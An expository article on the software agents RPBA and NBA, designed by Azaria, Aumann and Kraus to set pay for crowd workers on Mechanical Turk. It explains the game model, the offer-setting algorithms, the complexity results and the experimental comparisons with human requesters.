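# Sarit Kraus's agents that set pay for crowd workers

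## The problem of setting pay for many small jobs

Amos Azaria, Yonatan Aumann and Sarit Kraus, computer scientists at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, designed software agents that set the pay for small online jobs. An agent is a program that chooses actions on someone's behalf. Theirs offers pay to one person after another to get the same job done many times at the lowest average cost. Kraus has spent much of her career on programs that negotiate with people, and she received the ACM Autonomous Agents Research Award in 2007. Azaria was a doctoral student when they designed the agents. In *Automated Agents for Human Persuasion* (2012), a summary of his doctoral research, he called this line of work "reward giving" and listed it with disclosing information and giving advice as ways a program can lead people to choose the action it is designed to promote.

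Azaria, Aumann and Kraus presented the problem, two agents and a set of experiments in *Automated Strategies for Determining Rewards for Human Work*, at the 2012 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Toronto. They published an extended version, *Automated agents for reward determination for human work in crowdsourcing applications*, in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, online in December 2013 and in print in November 2014. This version adds a proof about how hard the problem is to compute.

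Both papers concern labour markets like Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon launched in 2005 where businesses could post tasks that computers did badly and people did easily, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Tasks usually paid a few cents each. The name comes from an 18th-century chess machine that was supposedly automatic but had a person secretly operating it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026). The researchers ran their experiments on the site, but nobody can repeat them there now because Amazon set its permanent closure for 30 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

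On such a site, requesters offer jobs and workers do them. If a requester needs several hundred people to fill in the same questionnaire and offers them all the same price, a high price overpays those who would have accepted less, and a low one turns many people away. Fitting the offer to each worker might save money. But when jobs are worth a few cents, a human manager's time would cost far more than any saving, so the journal paper describes individual pay-setting as "inapplicable if manually performed". A program can make the same decision thousands of times at almost no cost.

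### The Task Completion Game

Kraus and her colleagues modeled this situation as a formal game, which they called the Task Completion Game. The requester, here a software agent, needs a task done a fixed number of times. It faces an unlimited stream of workers, each of whom could do the task and may want money for it.

1. The requester brings in a worker and pays a recruitment cost.
2. It offers the worker a sum for doing the task, and pays a smaller offer cost for making the offer.
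3. The worker accepts or rejects. A worker who accepts does the task and collects the pay, and the requester turns to the next worker if it still needs more completions.
4. If the worker rejects, the requester either makes the same worker another offer, at another offer cost, or abandons that worker and recruits a new one.
5. The game ends when workers have done the task the required number of times.

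The requester wants to finish with the lowest total cost. Since the number of completions is fixed, this means minimising the cost per completed task, which is the total cost of recruiting workers, making offers and paying workers, divided by the number of completions. Workers make no counter-offers. Azaria and colleagues compare this to hiring, where an employer may improve an offer that a candidate has turned down, but candidates mostly say yes or no. Much of the earlier research on negotiation had studied two sides taking turns to make proposals.

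Most of the difficulty lies in step 4. In the experiments, recruiting a worker cost 20 cents and making an offer cost 4 cents. If a requester offers 10 cents and the first worker accepts, the completed task costs 20 + 4 + 10 = 34 cents. If the worker refuses but accepts a second offer of 15 cents, the total is 20 + 4 + 4 + 15 = 43 cents. If the requester instead replaces that worker and the next one accepts 10 cents, the total is 58 cents, because the requester has paid for recruitment twice. At these prices, raising the offer by less than 20 cents is cheaper than replacing the worker, but only if the worker accepts the higher offer. Whether people do so after refusing a lower one is an empirical question, and the two agents are built on opposite assumptions about it.

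In the Task Completion Game, the requester does not tell the worker its planned offers, so the worker does not know whether a given offer is the last one. Rejecting it may bring a higher offer or end the conversation. By contrast, in a related problem that the paper cites, Sandholm and Gilpin (2006) had a seller make take-it-or-leave-it offers to a series of buyers but required the seller to announce the whole sequence beforehand.

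A second version of the game divides the task into milestones, such as the sections of a long questionnaire, the classes of a course or the stages of an experiment. The worker receives separate pay for each milestone, but the task counts as done only if the same worker finishes all of them. Under stepwise pay, the requester sets the sum for each milestone just before it begins. Under upfront pay, the requester commits to the sums for all the milestones before the first one begins. Under either method, the worker may leave at any point and keep what they have earned.

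Here the requester can lose money on work it cannot use. For example, if a task has five milestones and stepwise pay of 10 cents for each, a worker who completes three has cost 20 cents for recruitment, 12 for three offers and 30 in pay. If that worker turns down the fourth offer and leaves, the requester has spent 66 cents and has no usable work, since the next worker must start again from the first milestone. The later a worker quits, the more the requester loses. A low offer for one milestone can therefore lose more money than it saves, and the requester has to estimate the chance that a worker will finish the task as well as the chance that they will accept the next offer.

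### What game theory recommends

A standard way to solve such a problem in game theory is to look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a set of plans, one for each player, such that at every point the game could reach, no player could do better by departing from their plan from there on. The definition excludes empty threats, which a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came.

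Azaria and colleagues state that the Task Completion Game has only one such equilibrium if the worker knows that the requester must get the task done and knows the most the requester can offer. The requester offers that maximum at once, and the worker, who would have refused anything less, accepts it.

The reasoning starts from the highest possible offer and works backwards. A worker who receives that offer accepts it, because no better one can follow. A worker who receives less considers what the requester will do after a refusal. The requester must complete the task, so it cannot give up. It could turn to somebody else, but that costs money, so the present worker can hold out for more. Suppose everyone expected workers to settle for 10 cents. With the costs used in the experiments, a replacement would then cost 20 + 4 + 10 = 34 cents, so the requester would rather pay the present worker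 anything up to 30 cents (plus 4 for the new offer). The worker therefore refuses 10 and waits for 30. But every later worker can reason in the same way, so a replacement actually costs 54 cents, and the present worker can hold out for 50. The expected price keeps rising in this way until it reaches the maximum. A requester that foresees this offers the maximum at the start and avoids the cost of making extra offers.

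The paper compares the result to one from an experiment in *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003), which introduced the "reverse ultimatum game". In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. In the reverse game, the proposer may answer each rejection with a better offer. The players in the experiment divided 25 tokens worth five US cents each. Every new offer had to be at least one token higher than the last, and both players had to keep a positive share. The proposer could stop at any time, which left both with nothing.

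In theory, the responder again has the advantage. An offer of 24 tokens, which leaves the proposer with one, is the best possible, so the responder accepts it. If the responder rejects a lower offer, the proposer can either stop and get nothing or continue and get at least one token. A proposer who cares only about money will continue, so the responder refuses every offer below 24.

People did not play this way. In the version with one responder and no deadline, the average accepted offer was 13.34 tokens, close to an even split. Proposers also walked away without an agreement in 38 of 300 games, carrying out a threat that is empty in theory. When responders turned down 13 tokens, bargaining collapsed about one time in five, so 13 was a sensible offer to accept.

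Another condition in the same study is closer to the Task Completion Game, because the proposer could abandon the first responder and start again with a second. Equilibrium analysis predicts that this option lowers the offer only from 24 tokens to 23. In the laboratory, the average accepted offer fell to 10.60 tokens, less than half of the total. The presence of a substitute therefore weakened the responder's bargaining position much more than predicted, and a requester on Mechanical Turk has a very large supply of substitutes.

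This is why Azaria and colleagues worked out the equilibrium strategy but did not use it. The strategy is right for workers who would refuse anything below the maximum, but many real workers accept much less, so it overpays nearly everyone. They note that it would do badly unless the maximum were unreasonably low. The equilibrium also depends on workers knowing the full rules of the game. Nobody told the participants these rules, so they could not have calculated how much to hold out for.

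### Predicting people, then optimising

The decision to set equilibrium play aside came from long experience. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) surveyed the agents that Kraus and her collaborators had built to deal with people, and most of those that followed equilibrium strategies had failed. An early one negotiated a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. Its equilibrium terms never changed, so it never compromised. The human negotiators became frustrated, and the talks often ended without agreement. In a later bargaining game, an equilibrium agent made very selfish offers in the final round, and people rejected most of them. An agent that had learned from data how people respond to offers did better than both the equilibrium agent and human players.

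These agents demanded too much. In the Task Completion Game, the equilibrium agent would instead give away too much. Both errors arise because the strategy is a best reply to a different opponent from the one the agent actually faces.

Kraus described her alternative in the 2017 Strachey Lecture. She argued that people are hard to predict because they do not maximise expected utility. They are sensitive to context, unsure of their own preferences, affected by complexity and short of self-control. Her method therefore starts with data on what people decide in the situation at hand. Where data are scarce, as they often are, findings from psychology and the other social sciences help to shape the model. Machine learning then predicts how a person will respond to each action the agent might take. She called this prediction "just the beginning". The designers then put it into an optimisation problem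 or a game-theoretic model, whose solution is the action the agent should take to pursue its goal.

To set pay, the agent predicts the probability that a worker will accept a given sum, possibly after refusing a smaller one. It then searches for the offers that minimise the expected cost per completed task. Errors in the predictions lead to errors in the offers, because even a correct search finds the best offers for the behaviour the agent predicted rather than for how its workers actually behave.

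Equilibrium strategies sometimes succeed with people, and Kraus's survey describes one that beat human players in the United States, Israel and China. It played a customer for whom two suppliers were competing, and she suspected that the competition made people accept terms they would otherwise have refused. In another game, where the players' aim was to make a profit, a learned model of behaviour brought no significant advantage over the assumption that people maximise their expected money. Pay for online work is also a matter of money, so it was not obvious in advance that a psychological model would be worth building. Kraus also found that moving an agent with a learned model to a new setting or culture meant collecting new data and adjusting the model again.

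### Why the best plan is hard to compute

The optimisation would be hard even with an accurate model of workers. The journal paper proves that the general problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method finds the best plan in every case without the running time becoming impractical as the problem gets larger, and most researchers believe that none exists.

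If offers can be any whole number of cents from 1 to 50, a requester could make a single worker any of about a thousand trillion different rising sequences of offers, and milestones multiply the choices. The proof shows that, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, no method can quickly find the best plan for every kind of worker population the general problem allows. This doesn't follow from the number of plans alone, because a clever method can sometimes skip nearly all the candidates. Particular cases may still be easy, and a requester may accept a good plan that isn't the best.

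A recent result on a related problem suggests that accepting an approximate answer does not always make the problem easier. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a requester with a fixed budget who offers contracts to workers one after another, where each worker chooses how much effort to put in. Finding the best adaptive plan is NP-hard even when each worker has only two possible actions and the work has only two possible outcomes. When the number of actions and outcomes is not limited, no fast method can guarantee a plan within any fixed factor of the best one, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. These proofs do not carry over directly to the Task Completion Game, which has no budget and no choice of effort.

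Azaria, Aumann and Kraus narrowed the problem by assuming that workers follow one of two simple patterns of behaviour, and built an agent on each assumption. The Reservation Price Based Agent (RPBA) may raise its offer after a refusal, while the No Bargaining Agent (NBA) never does. Under either assumption, a computer can quickly solve the problem for the basic game.

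## How the two agents model workers and choose offers

To make a first offer, both agents need information on how many people would accept a given sum. Azaria and colleagues built RPBA assuming that a refusal leaves the worker's price unchanged, and NBA assuming that a refusal raises it.

### RPBA: a fixed price for each worker

RPBA takes its name from the reservation price, the lowest pay at which a worker would do the task. Azaria and colleagues assumed that each worker has one such price, accepts any offer at or above it and rejects anything less. A worker with a reservation price of 15 cents will therefore accept 15 whether it is the first offer or comes after they have refused 10. They will never refuse 15 in the hope of getting 20, because they don't think about what the requester might do next. If people behave like this, a requester can start with a low offer and raise it after each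 refusal, paying less to workers with low reservation prices and still hiring the others.

To plan how to raise its offers, the agent needs to know how common each reservation price is. The researchers estimated this by running Vickrey auctions with a sample of 183 workers, because workers asked directly have a reason to name a high figure if they expect the answer to set their pay. In these auctions, each worker submits a sealed bid for doing the task. The lowest bidder does it and is paid the second-lowest bid.

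In this auction, the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the lowest rival bid, so no bid does better than the worker's true reservation price. Suppose a worker's reservation price is 10 cents. If the lowest rival bid is 15 cents, any bid below 15 wins the job and earns 15, so bidding 14 gains nothing over bidding 10, and bidding 16 loses a job the worker would have wanted. If the lowest rival bid is 7 cents, the worker can win only by bidding less than 7, and would then earn 7 cents, which is below their reservation price. The researchers divided the bidders into small groups, each with its own auction, so that everyone had a reasonable chance of winning.

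They also considered the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which needs no rival bidders. The worker names a sum and a computer draws a random number. If the number is higher than the sum, the worker does the task and receives the number as pay. If it is lower, the worker does not get the job. The worker again does best by answering honestly, because the answer cannot change the number. Azaria and colleagues chose the auction because Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux had found in 2004 that both methods gave biased answers but the auction's were more accurate. That study measured what consumers would pay for goods, so it is indirect evidence about what workers would accept for a job.

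### How RPBA finds its sequence of offers

Suppose the bids reveal distinct reservation prices r(1), r(2) and so on, from lowest to highest. Only these prices are worth offering, because an offer between two of them attracts the same workers as the lower one. Every plan has a cutoff, r(s), the highest price the requester will pay. Workers with reservation prices above the cutoff refuse every offer and leave. RPBA finds the cheapest plan for each possible cutoff.

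Once the cutoff is fixed, the last offer has to be r(s), and the agent only has to choose which lower offers to make first. Each extra offer costs 4 cents but saves money on workers who accept less. The agent chooses these offers by dynamic programming. It starts from the last decision, stores its cost in a table and uses the stored costs to make the decision before it.

Let T(i, j) be the expected further cost of a worker who has refused every price below r(j) and now receives an offer of r(i). Let a(i, j) be the share of such workers who accept it. Then:

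T(i, j) = offer cost + a(i, j) × r(i) + [1 − a(i, j)] × R(i)

R(i) is the expected cost of continuing after the worker refuses r(i). It equals the smallest of T(i+1, i+1), T(i+2, i+1) and so on up to T(s, i+1), because the agent will choose the cheapest next step. After the last offer, R(s) is zero, since the agent lets the worker go. When the table is full, the agent takes the cheapest opening offer, adds the recruitment cost and divides by the share of workers whose price is at or below the cutoff:

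cost(s) = [recruitment cost + smallest T(i, 1)] ÷ share of workers served

The division accounts for recruited workers who never accept an offer. If only 80% of workers ever accept, the requester recruits 1.25 workers on average for each completed task.

In an invented example, recruiting a worker costs 20 cents and making an offer costs 4, as in the experiments. Half the workers have a reservation price of 10 cents, 30% have one of 20 and 20% have one of 40. With the cutoff first set at 40, the calculation works backward from the last offer. Anyone who has refused both 10 and 20 must have a price of 40, so the final offer costs 4 + 40 = 44. Among those who have refused only 10, 60% have a price of 20 and 40% a price of 40. Offering them 20 next costs an average of 4 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 44 = 33.6, which is cheaper than offering 40 immediately, at 44. For a new worker, opening at 10 costs an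 average of 4 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 33.6 = 25.8, against 28.8 for opening at 20 and 44 for opening at 40. Every worker eventually accepts, so with recruitment included, offering 10, then 20, then 40 costs an average of 45.8 cents per completed task.

With a cutoff of 20, the best plan is to offer 10 and then 20. This costs 37 cents per worker, but only 80% of workers finish the task, so a completed task costs 46.25 cents. With a cutoff of 10, the cost is 29 cents per worker and only half finish, so a completed task costs 58 cents. A single offer of 20 to everyone would cost 50 cents. RPBA therefore chooses the three-step sequence. It offers 40 to the most expensive workers because that last offer costs 44 cents, while starting again with a new worker costs 45.8 cents on average.

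The running time grows with the cube of the number of distinct prices, because each cutoff has its own table and the size of a table grows with the square of that number. For 50 prices, this takes on the order of 125,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost at once. Because of the fixed-price assumption, the agent does not have to check every possible sequence of offers. It needs to store only the last price a worker refused, because earlier offers do not affect what the worker does next.

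### NBA: one offer to each worker

Trials of RPBA gave mixed results. Azaria and colleagues concluded that people often have no fixed price, and that within a reasonable range, the pay they want depends largely on their exchange with the requester. Workers seemed to want more once they learned that the price was negotiable. The researchers designed NBA to avoid this bargaining effect by making each worker one offer per task or milestone and recruiting somebody else if the worker refuses.

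The agent then needs only the acceptance curve u(x), the share of workers who would accept x cents as a first offer. Azaria and colleagues assumed that the curve is S-shaped, with few people accepting a very low sum, nearly everyone accepting a generous one, and the share rising fastest in between. To estimate it, they offered each of several sums to a different group of workers, 225 people in all, and fitted a curve to the shares that accepted. The groups had to be separate because someone who had already turned down one sum would no longer be responding to a first offer.

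If reservation prices were fixed, u(x) would be the share of workers with a reservation price of x or less, and an accurate auction would yield the same curve. But workers in an auction name a price, while NBA's method records whether they accept a stated one, which is the decision they will face when the agent is running. NBA can also keep learning, since every offer it makes adds another observation.

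The cost formula follows in two steps. Each worker costs the recruitment cost, the offer cost and, with probability u(x), the pay x. The requester needs 1/u(x) workers on average to get one acceptance. Multiplying the two gives:

cost(x) = (recruitment cost + offer cost) ÷ u(x) + x

NBA searches for the x that makes this smallest. A higher offer adds to the pay but spreads the cost of recruiting and offering over more acceptances, so the agent should raise the offer until another cent of pay saves less than a cent of those costs. In the example, going from 10 to 20 cents adds 10 cents of pay and cuts the other costs from 48 cents to 30, but going from 20 to 40 adds 20 cents and saves only 6. The best single offer is therefore 20 cents, for a total cost of 50 cents per completed task.

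If RPBA's assumption is right, this is 4.2 cents more than the three-step sequence. But if everyone who refuses once also refuses every later offer, the three-step sequence gets only the half of the workers who accept 10 and wastes two more offers on each of the rest. It then costs 33 cents per worker, or 66 per completed task, while the single offer of 20 still costs 50.

### The economic case against haggling

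Azaria and colleagues supported making a single offer by citing *Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983). Riley and Zeckhauser studied a seller who meets buyers one at a time and pays a fixed cost to bring in each new one, much as the requester pays for recruitment. The seller does not know what the object is worth to a buyer, but can commit to any bargaining plan and tells buyers the plan. They proved that the seller should name one price and turn away anyone who refuses it. Haggling lets the seller charge eager buyers more, but it also encourages them to refuse a high price and wait for a lower one, and this loss outweighs the gain.

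The proof covers any bargaining procedure. Under each procedure, a buyer's probability of getting the object depends on their valuation and cannot fall as that valuation rises. The seller's expected profit is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Such a sum is largest at an extreme, where every buyer above some valuation is certain to get the object and every buyer below it gets nothing. A single fixed price produces this outcome.

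The requester faces the seller's problem in reverse, and the solutions mirror each other. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and many buyers remain, Riley and Zeckhauser put the best price close to 1 − √c, where c is the cost of bringing in a buyer. If reservation prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then u(x) = x, and the x that minimizes NBA's formula is the square root of the combined recruitment and offer cost. In both cases, the buyer or worker should get better terms when finding a replacement costs more.

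The table shows the cost per completed task, in cents, of six plans in the invented example under three kinds of worker behaviour. In the last column, workers know all the offers in advance and lose nothing by waiting for the highest. Riley and Zeckhauser assumed the same about the buyers in their model.

| Offers | Prices stay fixed | One refusal leads to refusing everything | Workers wait for the highest offer |
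|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40 | 45.8 | 66 | 72 |
| 10, 20 | 46.25 | 62 | 55 |
| 20, 40 | 48.8 | 51 | 68 |
| 10 only | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 20 only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 only | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The single offer of 20 costs slightly more than the three-step sequence if reservation prices are fixed, but much less if they are not. NBA's rule is extreme, though, because some people who refuse a first offer may still accept a better one. Suppose some of those who refuse an offer then refuse every later one, while the rest keep to their reservation prices. The three-step sequence becomes more expensive than the single offer once about 34% of those who refuse 10 also refuse everything after it. Starting at 20 and rising to 40 remains cheaper than the single offer until that share reaches 60%, because only a fifth of workers refuse the first offer of 20. With a moderate bargaining effect, a good first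 offer and one raise could therefore cost less than either agent's choice. NBA's rule excludes such a plan, and RPBA does not choose it because its model has no bargaining effect.

The 1983 theorem does not explain the bargaining effect. In the theorem, buyers refuse because they know a better offer may follow, but workers in the Task Completion Game do not know the requester's plan. They might refuse a raised offer because they take it as a sign that more is coming, or because they are sticking to the answer they have given. A credible statement that the second offer was final might persuade some of them to accept in the first case, but it would not help in the second.

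The theorem also assumes that buyers are indifferent to risk. In *When to Haggle* (2001), Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser showed that haggling can increase the seller's profit when buyers dislike risk. The seller should then make a second offer after only some refusals, so that a buyer who refuses the first offer may end up with nothing. A worker who badly wants the job is in a similar position.

### What both models leave out

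Neither cost formula has a term for how well people do the work. This matters little when a requester can check the results and needs only acceptable work. Singer and Mittal (2013), in *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets*, limited their method mainly to tasks of that kind and argued that they make up a large share of crowd work. They excluded jobs like designing a logo, where better work is worth more. Pay can also affect quality. Yin and Chen (2015), in *Bonus or Not?*, cite an early study in which pay changed how much work people did but not how well they did it, and later studies in which bonuses for good performance improved the work. An agent that minimises the cost per completed task would not pay extra for that improvement.

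Azaria and colleagues noted that a worker who goes through several similar milestones may become skilled or bored, and that a bored worker may want more money for the next one. They left these effects to future research. *From Novice to Expert* (2026) models each worker's quality as rising with practice and then levelling off. Its algorithm estimates each worker's curve while deciding who gets the next task, but it does not set pay.

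Both agents assume that workers act independently and come from a population that doesn't change. If workers talked to one another, they would learn that RPBA raises its offers, and its costs would move towards those in the last column of the table. NBA is less exposed because it makes no second offer for workers to wait for. Workers could still agree to refuse low offers, which would change the acceptance curve.

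Past offers may alter the acceptance curve even if workers don't talk to each other. Frydrych (2026), in *Worker Utility as Hysteresis*, gives each worker two thresholds. A worker starts accepting a type of job when the pay reaches the upper threshold and stops when it falls to the lower one. Between the two, the worker does whatever they did last time. RPBA's fixed price is the special case in which the two thresholds are equal. In 36,891 transactions from a Polish gig-work platform, pay cuts reduced completion by more than equal rises increased it, as the model predicts. The data are observational, and Frydrych notes that only a randomised price experiment could show that past offers caused the difference. If they did, and a requester kept making low offers to the same workers, its old acceptance curve would overestimate how many would accept.

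The quantity both agents minimise excludes the cost of learning about workers, even though workers were paid in both the auctions and the trial offers. NBA's curves drew on 225 people across all versions of the game. Recruiting that many at the game's price of 20 cents each would cost $45, before any pay. That adds 45 cents to each task if the requester needs 100 completions, and less than half a cent if it needs 10,000. For smaller jobs, Azaria and colleagues suggested a questionnaire asking people what they would want for the task, which would be cheaper but probably less accurate.

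### Other ways to automate pay for crowd work

Other researchers have combined the learning with the hiring. Singer and Mittal have workers state their price and how many tasks they want, and use the early bids to compute a threshold price for those who arrive later. A worker's bid cannot change their own threshold, so workers do best by bidding honestly, as in the Vickrey auction. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (2014) adjusts performance-based pay as workers arrive, and *Finish Them!* (2014) varies the price over time to meet a deadline, which beat fixed prices by up to 30%. Yin and Chen trained a statistical model on data from 50 Mechanical Turk workers to predict how a 5-cent bonus affects the quality of the next answer, then used it to decide task by task whether to offer one. Never offering a bonus was the best of the simple rules they tested, and their best version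 gave the requester 27% more value than that, net of bonuses. Recent work on delivery resembles NBA. *The role of individual compensation and acceptance decisions in crowdsourced delivery* (2023) includes a version in which a driver's chance of accepting rises linearly with pay. Çınar, Archetti and colleagues (2025), in *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery*, use S-shaped curves that also depend on the detour and the number of stops, and compute a personal offer for each driver. Frydrych estimates the chance of acceptance with a neural network and a second machine-learning model. For about three-quarters of the Polish transactions, that chance was already above 80%, and the system recommended lower pay; for most of the rest, it recommended higher pay. It predicted that the total wage bill would fall by 21.3% while the share of jobs filled rose by 9.7 percentage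 points.

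## What the experiments found

Azaria and colleagues ran all their experiments on Mechanical Turk with workers in the United States. The task was to solve simple puzzles by finding one distinctive shape among others. Everyone received 11 cents for taking part, plus any pay for the task as a bonus. Workers first solved a few easy puzzles for no extra money, so they knew what the job was like before they received an offer. The basic game had one set of puzzles, while the milestone games had five sets that differed in the number of puzzles and shapes.

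The 2012 paper gives inconsistent numbers of participants. Its total of 1,152 consists of 60 people in a test of the bargaining effect, 183 in RPBA's auctions, 225 in NBA's trial offers and 684 in the comparison of the agents. Elsewhere it gives 903 for all the experiments and 594 for the comparison. The results support 684, because the average numbers of workers per completed task multiply out to exactly that total.

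### Refusing 1 cent, then refusing 4

For the bargaining test, the researchers split 60 workers into two groups of 30. They offered everyone in one group 4 cents for the task, and 24 accepted. They first offered everyone in the other group 1 cent, which 13 accepted, and then offered 4 cents to the 17 who had refused. Only one of the 17 accepted. Neither group knew whether a refusal would bring another offer.

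If workers had fixed reservation prices, the 1-cent offer would not have affected who accepted 4 cents. About 24 people in the second group would have been willing to work for 4 cents or less. Since 13 had already accepted 1 cent, about 11 of the remaining 17 should have accepted 4 cents. Azaria and colleagues compared the total acceptances, 24 against 14, and reported a probability below 0.01 that chance alone would produce such a gap. That figure is correct if one counts only gaps in the direction they predicted. Counting gaps in both directions gives about 0.015, which is still fairly strong evidence for a test of this size.

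On pay alone, raising the offer looks cheap. The second group earned 17 cents for 14 completed tasks, or 1.2 cents each, while the first group earned 4 cents each. The picture changes once the game's charges of 20 cents per recruit and 4 cents per offer are included:

- With a single offer of 4 cents, recruitment costs 600 cents, the 30 offers cost 120 and pay comes to 96. The total is 816 cents for 24 completions, or 34 cents each.
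- With 1 cent and then 4, recruitment again costs 600 cents, the 47 offers cost 188 and pay comes to 17. The total is 805 cents for 14 completions, or 57.5 cents each.

The two groups cost almost the same, but one did far more work. The case against bargaining therefore depends on how much it costs to lose a worker. If making offers were free, raising them would have been cheaper as long as recruiting a new worker cost less than about 3 cents. If each offer cost 4 cents to make, raising them would have been more expensive even with free recruitment.

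This sequence would have been a poor choice even if prices were fixed. If 11 of the 17 had accepted 4 cents, a completed task would have cost 35.2 cents, still more than 34, because the extra offers would have cost more than they saved in pay. The experiment is good evidence that a refusal can change what people do next. It is much weaker evidence on whether a sensible first offer followed by one raise would save money, since nobody in the test refused, say, 8 cents and was then offered 12.

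### Why a low offer might backfire

Azaria and colleagues did not settle on a psychological explanation, but they quoted Dale Carnegie's claim, from his self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, that people who have said no feel their pride requires them to stick to it. The 1-cent offer may also have offended people. The test cannot distinguish these explanations from the hope of a third offer, because no group was told that 4 cents was final.

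The result is surprising given research on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their judgements towards the first number they see. In an experiment the researchers cite, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people whether they would pay a sum equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number for an item, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits named higher prices. By the same logic, workers first offered 1 cent should find 4 cents generous.

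Anchoring affects workers on Mechanical Turk. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, gave each worker two tasks of the same kind, with a bonus of 4 to 32 cents for doing each one well. One experiment used a three-minute button-clicking task and another asked people to spot differences between pictures. When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size had no detectable effect on effort or quality, but changing the bonus between tasks did have an effect. In the clicking experiment, workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 clicks relative to those who had 4 cents both times. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents did worse by 36 clicks relative to that same group, although both groups had the same bonus for the second task.

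A low first sum made a later rise more motivating in one study and less acceptable in the other. The findings are compatible because Yin and colleagues studied workers who had not turned down an offer, and measured how hard they worked rather than whether they agreed to work. The refusal may matter more than the low sum. Both results cast doubt on RPBA's assumption of fixed prices.

The agents in the Task Completion Game always ask workers to decide whether to accept an offer, which may itself cause some of the refusals. In *The Wages of Pay Cuts*, Chen and Horton (2012) offered people doing online data entry less money to continue. Some quit when the researchers presented the cut as a choice. In another condition, the researchers just showed the next task with the lower price clearly labelled, and every worker completed it.

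Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, found another departure from fixed prices, as some workers seemed to aim for total earnings divisible by five. The pay these workers will accept for the next task presumably depends on what they have already earned. Horton and Chilton still found reservation wages a useful approximation for the population as a whole, with a median of $1.38 an hour and a roughly log-normal distribution. Such a distribution produces an S-shaped acceptance curve, which is what NBA assumes.

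There is no particular reason to attribute these results to the use of Mechanical Turk. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The online laboratory*, reproduced three classic experiments with online workers, including one in which people reverse a decision when its wording changes. But the strength of the bargaining effect could well depend on the rules. In Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth's reverse ultimatum game, responders knew that a refusal might bring a better offer, and most games still ended in agreement. The Mechanical Turk workers had no such knowledge, so a refusal may have felt more final to them.

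### The agents against four experienced requesters

To compare the agents with human judgement, Azaria and colleagues interviewed four people with significant experience as requesters on Mechanical Turk, explained the problem and asked each to write a policy. One made a single offer per milestone, as NBA does. The others tended to raise an offer after it was refused, usually once. RPBA and NBA each had to obtain 25 completed tasks in each version of the game, while the four experts' policies had to obtain eight each, 32 in total.

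The table gives the results per completed task, with money in cents. The split between pay and other costs comes from the published numbers of workers and offers.

| Game | Policy | Workers recruited | Recruitment and offers | Pay | Total cost | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | NBA | 1.44 | 34.6 | 8.0 | 42.56 | 69.4% |
| Single task | RPBA | 1.20 | 31.4 | 12.5 | 43.88 | 54.3% |
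| Single task | Experts | 1.22 | 30.4 | 17.7 | 48.13 | 68.0% |
| Five milestones, stepwise pay | NBA | 4.32 | 137.9 | 27.2 | 165.16 | 74.2% |
| Five milestones, stepwise pay | RPBA | 6.72 | 232.6 | 65.2 | 297.88 | 64.3% |
| Five milestones, stepwise pay | Experts | 1.31 | 52.0 | 132.3 | 184.30 | 86.1% |
| Five milestones, upfront pay | NBA | 3.56 | 116.5 | 23.5 | 140.00 | 77.7% |
| Five milestones, upfront pay | RPBA | 4.76 | 163.2 | 28.4 | 191.64 | 64.4% |
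| Five milestones, upfront pay | Experts | 1.66 | 59.2 | 141.8 | 200.97 | 87.0% |

NBA was the cheapest agent in all three games. With a single task, it offered 8 cents and needed 1.44 workers on average to get the task completed. Each worker cost 24 cents to recruit and ask, so a completed task cost 1.44 × 24 + 8 = 42.56 cents.

Two other figures for the single task conflict with the rest of the paper's data. The paper prints an average of two offers per completion for the experts, but a single task ends with exactly one acceptance, so a 68% acceptance rate implies about 1.5 offers. The table uses 1.5, which also fits the published cost of each expert's policy. RPBA's average cost leaves 12.5 cents for the worker, but the lowest offer in its published policy of 15, 25, 40 and 50 cents is 15. The totals fit exactly if the first offer was 12 cents and 24 workers accepted it, one accepted 25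 cents and five refused all four offers, so the printed 15 is probably a mistake. If the 15 is correct and the average is wrong, RPBA's cost would be about 46.8 cents, still less than the experts'.

The same arithmetic shows how many workers accepted each opening offer, and what a completed task would have cost if the requester had made no further offers.

| Opening offer (cents) | Workers who received it | Accepted | Cost with no second offer (cents) |
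|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (NBA) | 36 | 69% | 42.6 |
| 10 (one expert) | 11 | 73% | 43.0 |
| 12 (RPBA, inferred) | 30 | 80% | 42.0 |
| 17 (one expert) | 10 | 80% | 47.0 |
| 22 (two experts) | 18 | 89% | 49.0 |

The numbers are small, but the cost hardly changes for offers between 8 and 12 cents, because fewer refusals offset the higher offer. Three of the four experts opened well above that range, which accounts for most of their extra cost. Their later raises added cost without producing any completions. The fourth expert opened at 10 cents, raised to 15 after a refusal and paid 44.5 cents per task, less than 2 cents more than NBA.

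NBA's lead over RPBA in this game is too small to mean much. It totals 33 cents over 25 completions, and two more refusals of NBA's offer would have put RPBA ahead.

### Five milestones and many lost workers

The differences were much larger in the milestone games, where the earlier milestones are worth nothing if the worker quits before the end. Multiplying the number of offers by the acceptance rate gives the number of milestones each policy paid for. Under stepwise pay, RPBA paid for almost 16 milestones per completed task, so more than two-thirds of the work it bought was useless. NBA paid for between nine and ten, and the experts paid for five and a half.

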